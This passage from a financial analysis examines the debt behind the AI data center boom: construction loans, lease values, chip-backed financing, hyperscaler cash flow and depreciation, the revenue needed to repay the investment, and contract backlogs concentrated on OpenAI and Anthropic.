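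A loan covering 85% of a megawatt's $15 million cost is $12.75 million. If the finished megawatt is worth $25 million, the loan is only 51% of its value, and that value could fall by almost half before the collateral was worth less than the loan. If JPMorgan meant a gain of $25 million on top of recovering the cost, the implied value is $40 million and the loan is just 32% of it. Either way, the increase in value gives the lender more protection without the developer putting in more cash.

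The cushion consists of valuations that people worried about a bubble dispute. Share prices reflect hopes about future leases, renewals and growth, and they can fall quickly. A lender can seize a developer's building and lease but not its market capitalization, and by the time it has to seize them, the shares have probably already collapsed.

Defenders of these loans reply that lenders rely on long leases with strong tenants and don't need the shares to be worth anything. Beacon Point is a good test of this because Hut 8 disclosed enough about the rent to estimate the lease's value. The calculation below treats the income as 15 annual payments that grow by 3% a year and discounts them at the bonds' interest rate.

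$527 million × [1 − (1.03 ÷ 1.06129)^15] ÷ (0.06129 − 0.03) ≈ $6.1 billion

The contracted rent is therefore worth about $6.1 billion at the start of the lease, well above the $4.25 billion of debt. At a 10% discount rate, it would still be worth about $4.7 billion. Neither figure includes the building's value after the lease ends.

If each megawatt at Beacon Point were worth the $25 million in JPMorgan's example, the data center would be worth $8.8 billion. The lease accounts for $6.1 billion of that. Most of the remaining $2.7 billion would have to come from rent after the first 15 years, when the tenant has the option to renew but no obligation. Hut 8's bondholders don't need that later rent, but its shareholders need at least some of it to justify such a valuation.

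The defenders are largely right about Beacon Point, provided Hut 8 finishes the building. A 95% loan on a data center with a lease like this may well be safer than a 70% loan on one with no tenant. But the argument depends on the lease, and investors can't tell from an average ratio of 85% how many borrowers have leases this good.

### When the tenant or the building disappoints

AI chips become outdated much sooner than the buildings that house them. PIMCO warned that the useful life of AI hardware was shortening with each new generation of chips, and depreciation charges will later appear in the owners' accounts. The Beacon Point notes run for more than 16 years, so the tenant will probably replace its chips at least twice before investors are fully repaid.

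Those investors have little direct exposure to the chips, however. Beacon Point costs about $12.7 million per megawatt, based on its 95% loan-to-cost ratio. Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* estimates that an AI data center costs between $8 million and $14 million per megawatt without its chips and servers, and between $21 million and $31 million with them. The Beacon Point money must therefore be paying for the building and its electrical equipment, and the tenant must be supplying its own computers.

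The building can go out of date too. Hut 8 redesigned the first data hall at Beacon Point to suit newer Nvidia equipment and fitted in 57% more computing capacity on the same land and with the same power supply. A competitor that had finished a hall to the old design would now own a worse building. This hardly matters to lenders while a lease binds the tenant, but it could matter a great deal to those whose repayment depends on the tenant renewing.

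Some tenants are much weaker than Beacon Point's. CoreWeave has a junk rating, yet developers borrow against its leases, and JPMorgan underwrote one of those loans. New Project Media's *JP Morgan underwrites loan for EdgeConneX data center under lease with CoreWeave* shows how fast the terms can change. In August 2025 CoreWeave borrowed at 4 percentage points above a benchmark overnight rate, 9 points lower than in earlier financings. By early November investors were worried about an AI bubble and CoreWeave's borrowing costs were rising again. CoreWeave also cut its forecasts for the year, which it blamed on a developer supplying one of its data centers. A delay by one developer can therefore weaken a tenant whose rent other developers are counting on.

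Lenders can ask a stronger company to guarantee a weak tenant's rent, as Google does at River Bend. Clifford Chance classes bonds as junk when the guarantee is capped or starts only when rent does, because investors then bear the construction risk without a guarantor.

The guarantor, the tenant and the chip supplier may also have a stake in one another's success. PIMCO gives examples of suppliers and large customers that prepay for computing, promise to buy it, or support one another's borrowing. It calls this circular financing and doubts that the resulting demand is as reliable as demand from ordinary customers. For a lender, this means one piece of bad news could weaken the tenant, the guarantor and the building's resale value at the same time.

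Oracle is the most important case. In August 2026 JPMorgan's strategists identified seven high-grade data center financings that might come to market, and expected four of them to involve sites Oracle was developing with OpenAI, according to 金融界's *小摩：AI资本开支持续扩张 科技企业今年发债规模或达5400亿美元* (2026). S&P had recently downgraded Oracle, and its bonds were trading at spreads close to those of junk debt. Lenders to those projects would rely on Oracle's rent, and Oracle would rely heavily on OpenAI's payments for computing. The strategists still recommended Oracle's bonds as good value.

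### Commitments that hyperscalers have already made

Lenders sometimes obtain a residual-value guarantee, in which the tenant promises that the data center will be worth at least an agreed amount on a set date. For example, if the tenant guarantees $800 million and the owner can sell the building for only $500 million, the tenant pays the other $300 million. Clifford Chance cites the financing of Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana as a deal in which support from a financially strong tenant kept the bonds' credit quality close to the tenant's own.

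A guarantee like this protects the lender very well, but it moves the risk of falling data center prices to the tenant. The tenant is most likely to have to pay when there is too much computing capacity, and a hyperscaler's own cloud business would probably be suffering at the same time. Investors may assume that a tenant leasing its data centers has left the risk of ownership with the landlord, but the tenant has kept a good part of it.

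Ordinary leases are a much larger commitment. PIMCO counted $822 billion of future lease payments that hyperscalers had promised but not yet recorded on their balance sheets, up from $675 billion at the end of February 2026. A company generally records a lease once it can use the property, so a lease on a data center under construction appears only in the notes to the company's accounts.

The $822 billion adds up payments due over many years without discounting them, so the equivalent amount of debt is smaller. If all the leases resembled the one at Beacon Point, their present value would be roughly $510 billion. Adding these commitments to JPMorgan's $4.1 trillion would count some data centers twice, because much of the rent will go toward repaying landlords' project debt, which that total already includes.

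The commitments still matter to anyone who owns a hyperscaler's shares or bonds. JPMorgan's strategists took comfort from the hyperscalers' freedom to borrow less if debt became unattractive. That freedom applies to new bonds and projects, but not to signed leases. Clifford Chance advises developers to leave tenants almost no way out of these leases, which makes project lenders safer but the tenant's costs harder to cut. If demand for AI turned out lower than expected, a hyperscaler could stop ordering data centers but would still have to pay for those its landlords were finishing.

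### Loans secured on chips

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that computing equipment accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data center, so loans on buildings can cover only a minority of the spending. Hyperscalers can buy chips with cash or corporate debt. Companies without that option increasingly borrow against the chips. A separate company buys the chips with borrowed money, leases them to a user, and pledges the chips and the lease to its lenders.

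The loan is legally similar to one secured by a building, but the collateral loses value much faster. In the following example, a lender lends $80 million against $100 million of chips, whose resale value falls by 30% a year. The borrower repays the same amount of principal each year.

| Years since the loan | Value of the chips | Debt left on a five-year loan | Debt left on a ten-year loan |
|---|---|---|---|
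| 0 | $100 million | $80 million | $80 million |
| 1 | $70 million | $64 million | $72 million |
| 2 | $49 million | $48 million | $64 million |
| 3 | $34 million | $32 million | $56 million |

The balance on the five-year loan stays just below the value of the chips. The balance on the ten-year loan exceeds it after one year, and from then on the lender depends on the customer's payments. Even the five-year loan would exceed the chips' value if they lost 40% in the first year, because they would be worth $60 million against $64 million of debt. A careful lender would therefore want quick repayment and a customer who has agreed to pay for at least as long as the loan lasts.

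Some of these deals are already larger than any bond on a single data center. In early June 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone priced $35 billion of structured debt to lease Google's AI chips (TPUs) to the AI developer Anthropic. Google is also an investor in Anthropic, so the chip supplier and the customer are linked in the way that worries PIMCO. The debt's safety will depend largely on whether Anthropic's revenue keeps growing.

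In their August report, JPMorgan's strategists called chip-backed financing an important next phase and thought the market could reach trillions of dollars. 金融界 gives the date for this as the end of the century, almost certainly a mistranslation of "the end of the decade".

The June funding plan has no separate line for chip loans, and its allowances for structured products and leveraged finance are too small to cover lending on that scale. Most of the loans would have to fill part of the $1.4 trillion gap that the plan leaves to alternative capital, or replace some of the corporate bonds. If they fill the gap, the least certain part of the plan will depend on loans secured by chips, which lose value faster than the other collateral.

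## What it means to say the hyperscalers are profitable

Most of the loans and bonds behind the build-out depend on the hyperscalers' ability to pay, either directly or through a lease. JPMorgan's main reason for not worrying was that these companies are very profitable. "Profitable" has three common meanings, and the evidence for each is different.

People call a company profitable when it earns an accounting profit or when its operating cash flow is strong. Accounting profit is revenue minus costs, including depreciation, which spreads the price of a building or chip over the years the company expects to use it. The return on the AI investment compares the cost of the data centers and chips with the extra cash they bring in over their lives.

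Estrada wrote that "profitability remains intact" and cited JPMorgan's forecast of operating cash flow. The forecast can't show that AI spending is profitable, because operating cash flow excludes that spending. If Meta bought twice as many chips next quarter, its operating cash flow would barely change.

A company's overall profit doesn't show how much it earns from AI. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of Meta's $64.6 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings* (2026). AI helps Meta choose which ads to show, but outsiders can't tell how much of that money Meta would have made without its newest data centers. In his outlook for the year, *Smothering Heights*, Cembalest (2026) warned of a possible "metaverse moment", in which the hyperscalers' profits disappoint after $1.3 trillion of capex and research.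 The phrase refers to Meta's attempt to build virtual worlds, which lost billions of dollars a year while the company as a whole stayed profitable.

### Record profit with negative free cash flow

Depreciation explains how a company can report record profits while spending more cash than it takes in. The company in this example starts with no chips, writes off each purchase evenly over five years, and pays no tax or interest. All figures are in billions of dollars.

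| Year | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Depreciation | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 46 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 12 | 48 |
| 3 | 80 | 90 | −10 | 30 | 50 |
| 4 | 80 | 90 | −10 | 48 | 32 |

In year 3 the company makes its highest profit yet, but it needs $10 billion from savings or investors. Only $18 billion of the $90 billion it spends on chips that year is deducted from profit, along with $12 billion of depreciation on earlier purchases. In year 4 it takes in and spends the same amount of cash as in year 3, yet its profit falls by more than a third because depreciation rises by another $18 billion.

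Amazon is a real example of year 3. Amazon (2026) announced its highest operating margin ever, 13.9%, for the third quarter of 2026. Its free cash flow over the 12 months to September was minus $42.4 billion, down from $14.8 billion a year earlier.

Alphabet has a lot of depreciation still to come. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $51.4 billion on capex in the third quarter and recorded $8.4 billion of depreciation. If Alphabet kept spending at that rate, depreciation would eventually reach $51.4 billion a quarter too. Its operating income before depreciation was $48.9 billion, so at today's revenue it would then make an operating loss. This would happen slowly, because buildings take decades to write off. Alphabet is spending the money because it expects revenue to grow, but revenue has to grow a good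 deal just to keep profit where it is.

Net income can mislead for reasons unrelated to data centers. Alphabet's operating income rose 30% in the quarter while its net income fell 24%, mainly because it lost $8.7 billion on shares it owns after a large gain a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Meta (2026) reported a 37% fall in operating income, but the tax figures in the same release imply that net income more than tripled, to about $10 billion, because a tax charge had wiped out most of the previous year's profit. Legal costs of $9.9 billion caused the fall in operating income, which would otherwise have risen about 11%.

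Paper gains can distort even the stock market's total profits. In *U.S. earnings are exceptional. Stocks are playing catch-up*, Gupta and Roberts (2026) put second-quarter growth in S&P 500 earnings at nearly 52%, or about 32% without one-time investment gains at two large companies. Operating income is therefore a better guide to how the hyperscalers' businesses are doing, though it still depends on how quickly they write off their chips.

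### The dispute over how long chips last

A company estimates the useful life of its equipment, within limits its auditors will accept. The big cloud companies have generally used five or six years for servers. Skeptics think AI chips lose their value faster than that, which would mean the companies are now reporting too little depreciation and too much profit.

The choice can greatly change reported profit. In the example above, the company would report $55 billion of profit in year 3 if it wrote off its chips over six years, but only $30 billion if it wrote them off over three. With the shorter life, profit would have fallen every year, from about $43 billion to $40 billion to $30 billion. Free cash flow in year 3 would be minus $10 billion either way.

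How long the chips keep earning money matters more to investors than the accounting does. Suppose a company spends $60 billion on chips that bring in $15 billion a year after running costs. If the chips last four years, the company breaks even. If they last five years, it earns a return of about 8% a year, and if they last six, about 13%.

The argument for short chip lives is that new chips do more work for the same electricity, so when power is scarce, an owner may want to replace an old chip that still works. 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, warned that if companies replaced hardware faster than expected, they could face higher depreciation or write-downs. PIMCO made a similar point about each new generation of chips.

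The best evidence that AI chips have long useful lives comes from Oracle. In the quarter to August 2026, it renewed or resold every expiring contract for AI chips for 20% more than the original price, and most of those chips were at least four years old, according to 龙 in *甲骨文电话会*. Customers were using 97.9% of its chips. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI chips are nearly worthless after three years.

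Oracle's account doesn't settle how long chips stay useful, because it describes a shortage, when customers will rent almost anything. Chips that are now four years old also date from before the boom, when far fewer existed. The enormous numbers bought in 2025 and 2026 will turn four around 2030. If computing power is plentiful by then, customers will probably give up the oldest chips first. A three-year life looks too pessimistic on the evidence so far, but nobody has yet tested a six-year life in a normal market.

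The question is becoming more important because chips make up a growing share of capex. About 75% of Microsoft's capex in the quarter to September went on short-lived equipment such as chips, compared with half in the same quarter a year earlier, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). Total capex rose 30% to $45.2 billion, so spending on short-lived equipment nearly doubled, from about $17 billion to $34 billion. Spending on everything else, such as land and buildings, fell by about a third. Microsoft should start earning revenue from its spending sooner as a result, but it will also have to replace more of what it bought within a few years.

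### JPMorgan's argument and the latest results

As Estrada reported it, JPMorgan's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The hyperscalers' operating cash flow will pass $900 billion by 2027.
2. They are borrowing by choice, because terms are good.
3. They can reduce their debt later.
4. The investment cycle is therefore sound for now.

The hyperscalers' profits are mainly a reason to think they can pay their debts. They could do that even if their AI investment earned a poor return, as long as their other businesses kept bringing in enough cash.

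The latest quarterly results, in billions of dollars, give some idea of how it is holding up. Oracle's quarter ended in August 2026 and the others' in September. The last column shows how much each company would have had to cut its capex to bring free cash flow up to zero.

| Company | Capex | Operating cash flow | Free cash flow | Cut needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 75.9 | 42.4 | −33.5 | 44% |
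| Alphabet | 51.4 | 42.3 | −9.1 | 18% |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | About 64 | 18.6 | None |
| Meta | 34.9 | 32.8 | −2.1 | 6% |
| Oracle | 28.5 | 23.1 | −5.4 | 19% |
| Total | 235.9 | About 204 | −31.5 | 13% |

Adding capex to free cash flow gives the operating cash flow of Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Amazon's capex comes from 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, and Oracle's figures come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). Microsoft's result could be off by a few billion dollars because its capex includes leased equipment, which it doesn't pay for up front.

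JPMorgan's forecast of operating cash flow looks realistic. At this quarter's rate, the five companies would generate about $820 billion a year, so they need growth of only about 10% to pass $900 billion in 2027. Amazon's operating cash flow grew 29% over the past year, and Alphabet's rose 13% over the first nine months of 2026.

Capex, however, is running well above JPMorgan's $650 billion forecast for 2026. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counted more than $515 billion in capex by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta through the end of September. The four companies now plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion for the year.

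The hyperscalers' capex exceeded their operating cash flow sooner than the June forecasts implied. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *The AI investment boom is reshaping stock market winners* (2026) put AI capex at 33% of operating cash flow in 2023 and an estimated 93% in 2026. The firm's *Weekly Market Recap* (2026), also published in June, put the 2026 estimate at 100%. In the latest quarter, total capex for the five companies was about 115% of operating cash flow.

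JPMorgan's forecasts for 2027 imply capex of about 122% of cash flow, leaving a $200 billion shortfall before dividends and share buybacks. By late October, 王 reported that the industry expected capex of $1.3 trillion for 2027, which would double the shortfall to $400 billion unless cash flow also beat the forecast.

Operating cash flow also makes the companies look a little richer than they are, because it excludes wages paid in shares. Alphabet gave employees $8.6 billion of stock in the third quarter. Issuing the stock used no cash, but Alphabet would have to spend cash on buybacks to keep its share count from rising.

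One quarter can exaggerate in the other direction too. Alphabet's operating cash flow fell 13% even though its business was growing, mostly because it had $17.4 billion tied up in things such as unpaid customer bills and unsold goods. Without that, its free cash flow would have been positive, at about $8 billion. But not all of this is noise, because Alphabet now sells its own AI chips, and its inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September. AI chips use up cash whether Alphabet stocks them to sell, which reduces operating cash flow, or uses them in its own data centers, which counts as capex.

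Another JPMorgan team's forecast seems to contradict all this, probably because it covers the whole technology sector. Rallies' *JPMorgan Raises Tech Buyback Forecast to $900 Billion on Strong Cash Flows* reports that Panigirtzoglou's strategists expected the sector to bring in more cash than it needed through 2030 and to pay out $900 billion in buybacks and dividends in 2026. When Amazon buys chips from Nvidia, Amazon's free cash flow falls and Nvidia's rises, so the sector can have a large surplus while most of the hyperscalers have none. Nvidia's surplus helps Oracle only if Nvidia, or somebody Nvidia pays, lends to Oracle or invests in it.

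### Is the borrowing a choice?

According to Estrada, the analysts suggested that higher debt reflected "a strategic choice" to borrow while conditions were favorable. Borrowing is a choice for a company with enough cash to fund its plans. But once a company's capex exceeds its operating cash flow, how much choice it has depends on how practical the alternatives are.

Microsoft's operating cash flow exceeded its capex by $18.6 billion, the largest surplus of the group. Part of the surplus came from suppliers delivering computing capacity late, which left capex nearly $5 billion below plan. Microsoft would have had a surplus even without the delays, so it does not need to borrow to build data centers.

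Meta is close to that position. A 6% cut in capex would have closed its shortfall. Investors still sold its shares heavily after the results, and Phillips (2026) reported in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that they seemed to be growing wary of the spending.

Alphabet fits JPMorgan's description well. It was $9.1 billion short in the quarter but raised $41.1 billion, $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares. A company borrowing only out of necessity would have raised much less. But Alphabet may have been preparing for the next quarter. To meet its 2026 plan, it had to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion by the end of December, which would leave it $21 billion to $31 billion short if operating cash flow stayed the same. It had also stopped buying back shares, which suggests that it had less cash to spare than a year earlier.

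Amazon has less room. It would have had to cut its capex by 44% in the third quarter to avoid a shortfall, though only by 20% over the past 12 months. Andy Jassy, its chief executive, told investors that the company could afford its plan, and he is probably right, since Amazon's operating cash flow was $168.3 billion over those 12 months and lenders are eager to buy its bonds. But Amazon expects to spend even more in 2027, and it can't carry out the whole plan without adding savings or outside money to its operating cash flow. It can still choose where to get the money and how fast to build.

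Oracle has the least choice, and was already paying much more to borrow than the others. It expects capex of $90 billion to $95 billion in the financial year to May 2027, about as much as its forecast revenue of at least $90 billion. Alphabet's capex was 40% of its revenue in the third quarter. Oracle has sought outside funding, and says its latest $30 billion of AI contracts require no extra funding from Oracle because of arrangements such as customers paying in advance or bringing their own hardware. It expects to pay no more than $70 billion of this year's capex in cash itself. These arrangements are sensible, but a company with plenty of its own cash would need them less.

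Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) described a widening divide, with infrastructure costs forcing some of Microsoft's rivals to rely more on capital markets. That description fits Oracle and, to a lesser extent, Amazon better than JPMorgan's claim that borrowing is a choice. For the hyperscalers as a group, JPMorgan's claim was truer in June than by October.

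Savings could cover a shortfall for a while. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together had about $430 billion of cash and marketable securities at the end of March, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Insights on Artificial Intelligence*. If they could use all of it, they could cover a shortfall of $200 billion a year for about two years. But Microsoft has no reason to spend its savings on Amazon's data centers, and every company wants to keep some cash for emergencies.

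It is also unclear whether the hyperscalers could choose to build less. J.P. Morgan Asset Management calls the spending partly "existential", because a company that missed the shift to AI might lose its dominance. An executive who believes this will be very reluctant to cut capex when bond yields rise. JPMorgan's credit strategists saw the hyperscalers as borrowers who could turn down a bad offer, but a company that thinks its survival depends on the money is likely to accept a much worse one.

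### Can they reduce their debt later?

A company can pay down debt with free cash flow, savings, or money from selling shares or other assets. Free cash flow probably won't help the group much before 2028. According to 王, S&P Global expected six companies (the usual five hyperscalers and SpaceX) to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. Until then, their combined debt is more likely to rise than fall.

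The hyperscalers can afford quite a lot more debt. J.P. Morgan Asset Management puts their average net debt, meaning debt minus cash, at about 0.8 times EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax and depreciation. The typical high-grade borrower owes 2.6 times EBITDA. If the group's EBITDA were about the same as the $900 billion of operating cash flow that JPMorgan expects, it could add roughly $1.6 trillion of net debt before reaching that ratio. That would cover a $200 billion annual shortfall for eight years.

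This is the best argument for JPMorgan's confidence, though we can't learn much about the weakest company from an average. Microsoft's room to borrow doesn't make Oracle's debt any safer. Judging debt by EBITDA during a chip boom is also a little circular, because EBITDA leaves out depreciation. A company that has to replace its chips every five years can't spend the same money on new chips and on repaying bondholders.

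Oracle's finance chief, Hilary Maxson, told investors that once a project was running, nearly all of its after-tax EBITDA would become free cash flow. That may well be true for several years, since the company has already paid for the building and the chips, but only until the chips need replacing, unless the customer agrees to pay for the new ones.

Cutting capex would work much faster than waiting for growth. Over the past 12 months Amazon spent about $211 billion on capex, after subtracting incentives and the proceeds of asset sales. If it had spent half as much, it would have had about $63 billion of free cash flow instead of a $42 billion outflow. In this sense JPMorgan is right that the hyperscalers could start reducing their debt within a year or so of deciding to.

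It is harder for the hyperscalers to cut spending they have already committed to, such as leases on unfinished data centers. Alphabet's latest filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments running past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). That is more than five times its planned capex for 2026. Companies don't usually have to pay such commitments all at once, and they may be able to cancel or renegotiate some.

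Companies could raise money without any cuts by selling shares, as Alphabet has done on a large scale. This works best when investors are optimistic. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% on 29 October, the day after it reported its results, partly because of the cash it was using. At the lower price after that drop, its largest ever in one day, Alphabet would have to issue about 14% more shares to raise the same amount. A company that waits to reduce its debt until investors lose faith in AI will have to issue more shares to raise the money it needs.

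## Whether AI revenue can repay the investment

A hyperscaler with a large advertising or retail business can repay its lenders even if its AI data centers lose money. The data centers pay off only if customers buy enough AI, and the midyear outlook leaves open whether they will. Estrada reported that investors were still divided on how long returns would take to match the spending.

### How much revenue would be enough

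Analysts usually start with the cost of the data centers and a return that investors would accept, then calculate the yearly revenue needed to produce that return. They also have to assume an asset life, which is how many years the equipment keeps earning, and a cash margin, which is the share of revenue left after running costs such as electricity and staff but before the cost of the data centers.

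Required revenue = investment × return ÷ [1 − (1 + return)^−life] ÷ margin

For example, $100 of chips that last five years must bring in about $26 of cash a year to return 10%. If running costs take 40% of revenue, customers have to pay about $44 a year.

JPMorgan's credit strategists estimated in November 2025 that a 10% return on their modeled investment through 2030 would take about $650 billion of revenue a year "into perpetuity", according to Tom's Hardware's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend*. That is $34.72 a month from every iPhone user, though the strategists expected businesses to pay most of it. The estimate comes from the same report as the $5.1 trillion total. Stephanie Aliaga of J.P. Morgan Asset Management cited that report when she repeated the $650 billion figure in January 2026, which confirms that the estimate is genuine.

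Aliaga doesn't give the margin or asset life behind the $650 billion estimate. A 10% return on $5.1 trillion is $510 billion a year, or 78% of $650 billion, so the estimate would be enough if the cash margin were nearly 80% and the data centers never wore out. Even with no running costs, the equipment would have to last 16 years to return 10%, but the big cloud companies write off their servers over five or six. The strategists may have modeled an investment smaller than the full $5.1 trillion, or left out the cost of replacing chips. Either way, $650 billion is better read as a minimum than as a forecast of what the build-out needs.

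Scaling the estimate to the June total of $5.5 trillion gives about $700 billion a year, and scaling it to November's $7 trillion gives about $890 billion. More realistic asset lives raise the required revenue much further. The table shows the yearly revenue needed for a 10% return on $5.5 trillion, assuming two-thirds of the money buys computing equipment and the rest buys buildings and power equipment that last 20 years.

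| Life of the computing equipment | 40% cash margin | 60% cash margin | 80% cash margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $4.2 trillion | $2.8 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| 5 years | $3.0 trillion | $2.0 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| 6 years | $2.6 trillion | $1.8 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| 8 years | $2.3 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| Nothing ever wears out, including buildings | $1.4 trillion | $0.9 trillion | $0.7 trillion |

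These figures assume that revenue arrives in full as soon as the money is spent. Any delay would raise them.

A cash margin of around 60% seems reasonable. In the third quarter of 2026, operating profit was 39% of revenue at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and 36% at Google Cloud, but those margins are lower partly because they include depreciation, which the cash margin excludes. At a 60% cash margin, and if chips last five years, the build-out would need about $2 trillion in revenue a year, three times JPMorgan's estimate.

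The assumed rate of return matters less. S&P Global (2026) argues that investment booms begin to reverse when the return on the next project no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. If investors accepted 6%, roughly what the Beacon Point bonds pay, the requirement would fall only from $2 trillion to $1.7 trillion, because most of the money goes toward recovering chip costs before the chips wear out.

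Other estimates are also well above $650 billion. PIMCO thought planned capacity could serve 4.9 billion monthly users, who would bring in about $1.2 trillion a year at $20 a month each. The venture capitalist Tunguz calculated that servicing roughly $4 trillion of data center debt would take $1.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion of AI revenue a year by 2030. The investment bank Panmure thought the hyperscalers needed an extra $2 trillion to $5 trillion a year, according to Fortune (2026).

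Revenue on this scale is conceivable. J.P. Morgan Asset Management cites a Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that the generative AI market will reach about $2.3 trillion by 2032, more than a fifth of all technology spending. But if the build-out needs $2 trillion in revenue, even this optimistic forecast leaves only a small margin.

It also matters whose revenue analysts count. If a company pays an AI developer $100 and the developer pays a cloud company $60 for computing, the two report $160 in total revenue, but only $60 reaches the owner of the data center. The table gives estimates of the revenue data center owners need. Final customers would have to pay more, because AI developers have other costs and want to make a profit.

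### What customers are paying now

Cloud companies' sales are the best evidence of demand. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in the third quarter to $30.7 billion, and its operating income tripled to $11.1 billion, Xinhua reported. Amazon reported that AWS's revenue grew 39% to $46.0 billion, its fastest growth in nearly five years. At an annual rate, the two businesses' combined revenue was about $114 billion higher than a year earlier.

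Amazon's accounts allow a rough test of whether this is enough. If chips last five years and the margin is 60%, each dollar of investment needs about 36 cents of yearly revenue. Amazon spent about $116 billion on capex in the 12 months to September 2025, which would require $42 billion of revenue a year. Over the next 12 months, AWS's revenue rose at an annual rate of about $52 billion, which is above the required amount.

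Amazon's capex in the latest 12 months was $211 billion, and the company would need another $76 billion a year in revenue to earn a 10% return on it. Amazon's Andy Jassy optimistically expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in 2027. Growth of 40% from AWS's current annual rate of $184 billion would add $74 billion, which is about what Amazon needs. This comparison slightly overstates the revenue needed from AWS because some of the capex pays for retail warehouses, but it also counts some AWS growth that has nothing to do with AI.

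J.P. Morgan Asset Management adds that tenants have already leased more than 80% of the data center capacity under construction, and that only 1.4% of space in the major US markets is vacant. Empty buildings are therefore unlikely in the next year or two. These figures are weaker evidence of final demand, since the tenants are mostly cloud companies and AI developers that are guessing how much their customers will buy.

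The two largest independent AI developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI took in $10 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). At these rates, the two companies would bring in $108 billion a year, about a sixth of JPMorgan's $650 billion.

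If OpenAI and Anthropic alone had to bring in $2 trillion a year by late 2031, their combined revenue would have to grow by about 79% a year. It has more than quintupled over the past year, but growth is already slowing. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, compared with 144% the quarter before. OpenAI's annualized revenue (its latest monthly revenue multiplied by 12) was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report covered in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI says it is still growing rapidly. Two months are too few to establish a trend, but a few quarters without growth would invalidate most of the forecasts behind the build-out.

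OpenAI's revenue appeared to fall from $70 billion to $50 billion earlier in the autumn, mostly because the two figures were calculated differently. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in its revenue and OpenAI doesn't, so investors had raised OpenAI's figure to make it comparable with Anthropic's. On 8 October, the day the Financial Times reported the lower figure, CoreWeave's shares fell 8% and Oracle's fell 6%. The timing doesn't prove that the report caused the falls, but both companies depend heavily on orders from AI developers.

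OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, spending more than $2 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic's operating loss was much smaller, at $567 million, or about 3% of its revenue, and it had made a profit the quarter before. Anthropic's net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

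Anthropic attributed its operating loss mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts. Those costs are revenue for the companies that own the data centers, so the spending behind an AI developer's losses can make a cloud company look healthier. This can last only while the developer's investors are willing to cover the losses.

### A backlog that rests on two customers

A revenue backlog is the money a company expects from signed contracts it hasn't yet fulfilled. Companies also publish a similar figure, remaining performance obligations (RPO), under accounting rules. *Revenue Backlog vs RPO* (Sean, 2026) puts CoreWeave's backlog at $132.5 billion and its RPO at $132.3 billion at the end of September. The RPO figure includes $10.0 billion of deferred revenue, which customers have already paid, so that part of the backlog will bring in no new cash.

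Gupta and Roberts put the three largest cloud companies' backlogs at nearly $1.7 trillion in August and saw this as a sign that demand could exceed supply for years. AWS alone had a backlog of $578 billion by the end of September, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to 鲍. That equals about three years of AWS revenue at the current rate.

Much of this money is supposed to come from OpenAI and Anthropic. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts signed contracts for AI computing at their maximum value.

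| Buyer | Signed contracts | What is known about cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $730.4 billion | Terms mostly undisclosed |
| Anthropic | $671.5 billion | $441.7 billion non-cancelable, $218 billion partly cancelable |
| Microsoft | $70.9 billion | None classed as non-cancelable |
| Meta | $65.2 billion | None classed as non-cancelable |

Oracle's share is about $300 billion, all from OpenAI. Microsoft's is about the same size, with $250 billion from OpenAI. Amazon has $248 billion from the two developers, which would be 43% of the AWS backlog if all of it were counted there. Growth in one cloud company's backlog therefore does little to confirm growth in another's, because much of both comes from the same two customers.

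Anthropic's contracts look firmer. The company must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon at least $110.0 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, even if it never uses the computing capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. But it pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, and AIStockWire notes that Anthropic can leave any of the deals if the supplier doesn't fix a serious breach.

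Some suppliers may struggle to deliver. Cape Fear Advisors found that the AI developers' commitments to Nscale, a young cloud company, were 3,133 times Nscale's annual revenue. Investors can infer very little about what Nscale will earn from a backlog of that size.

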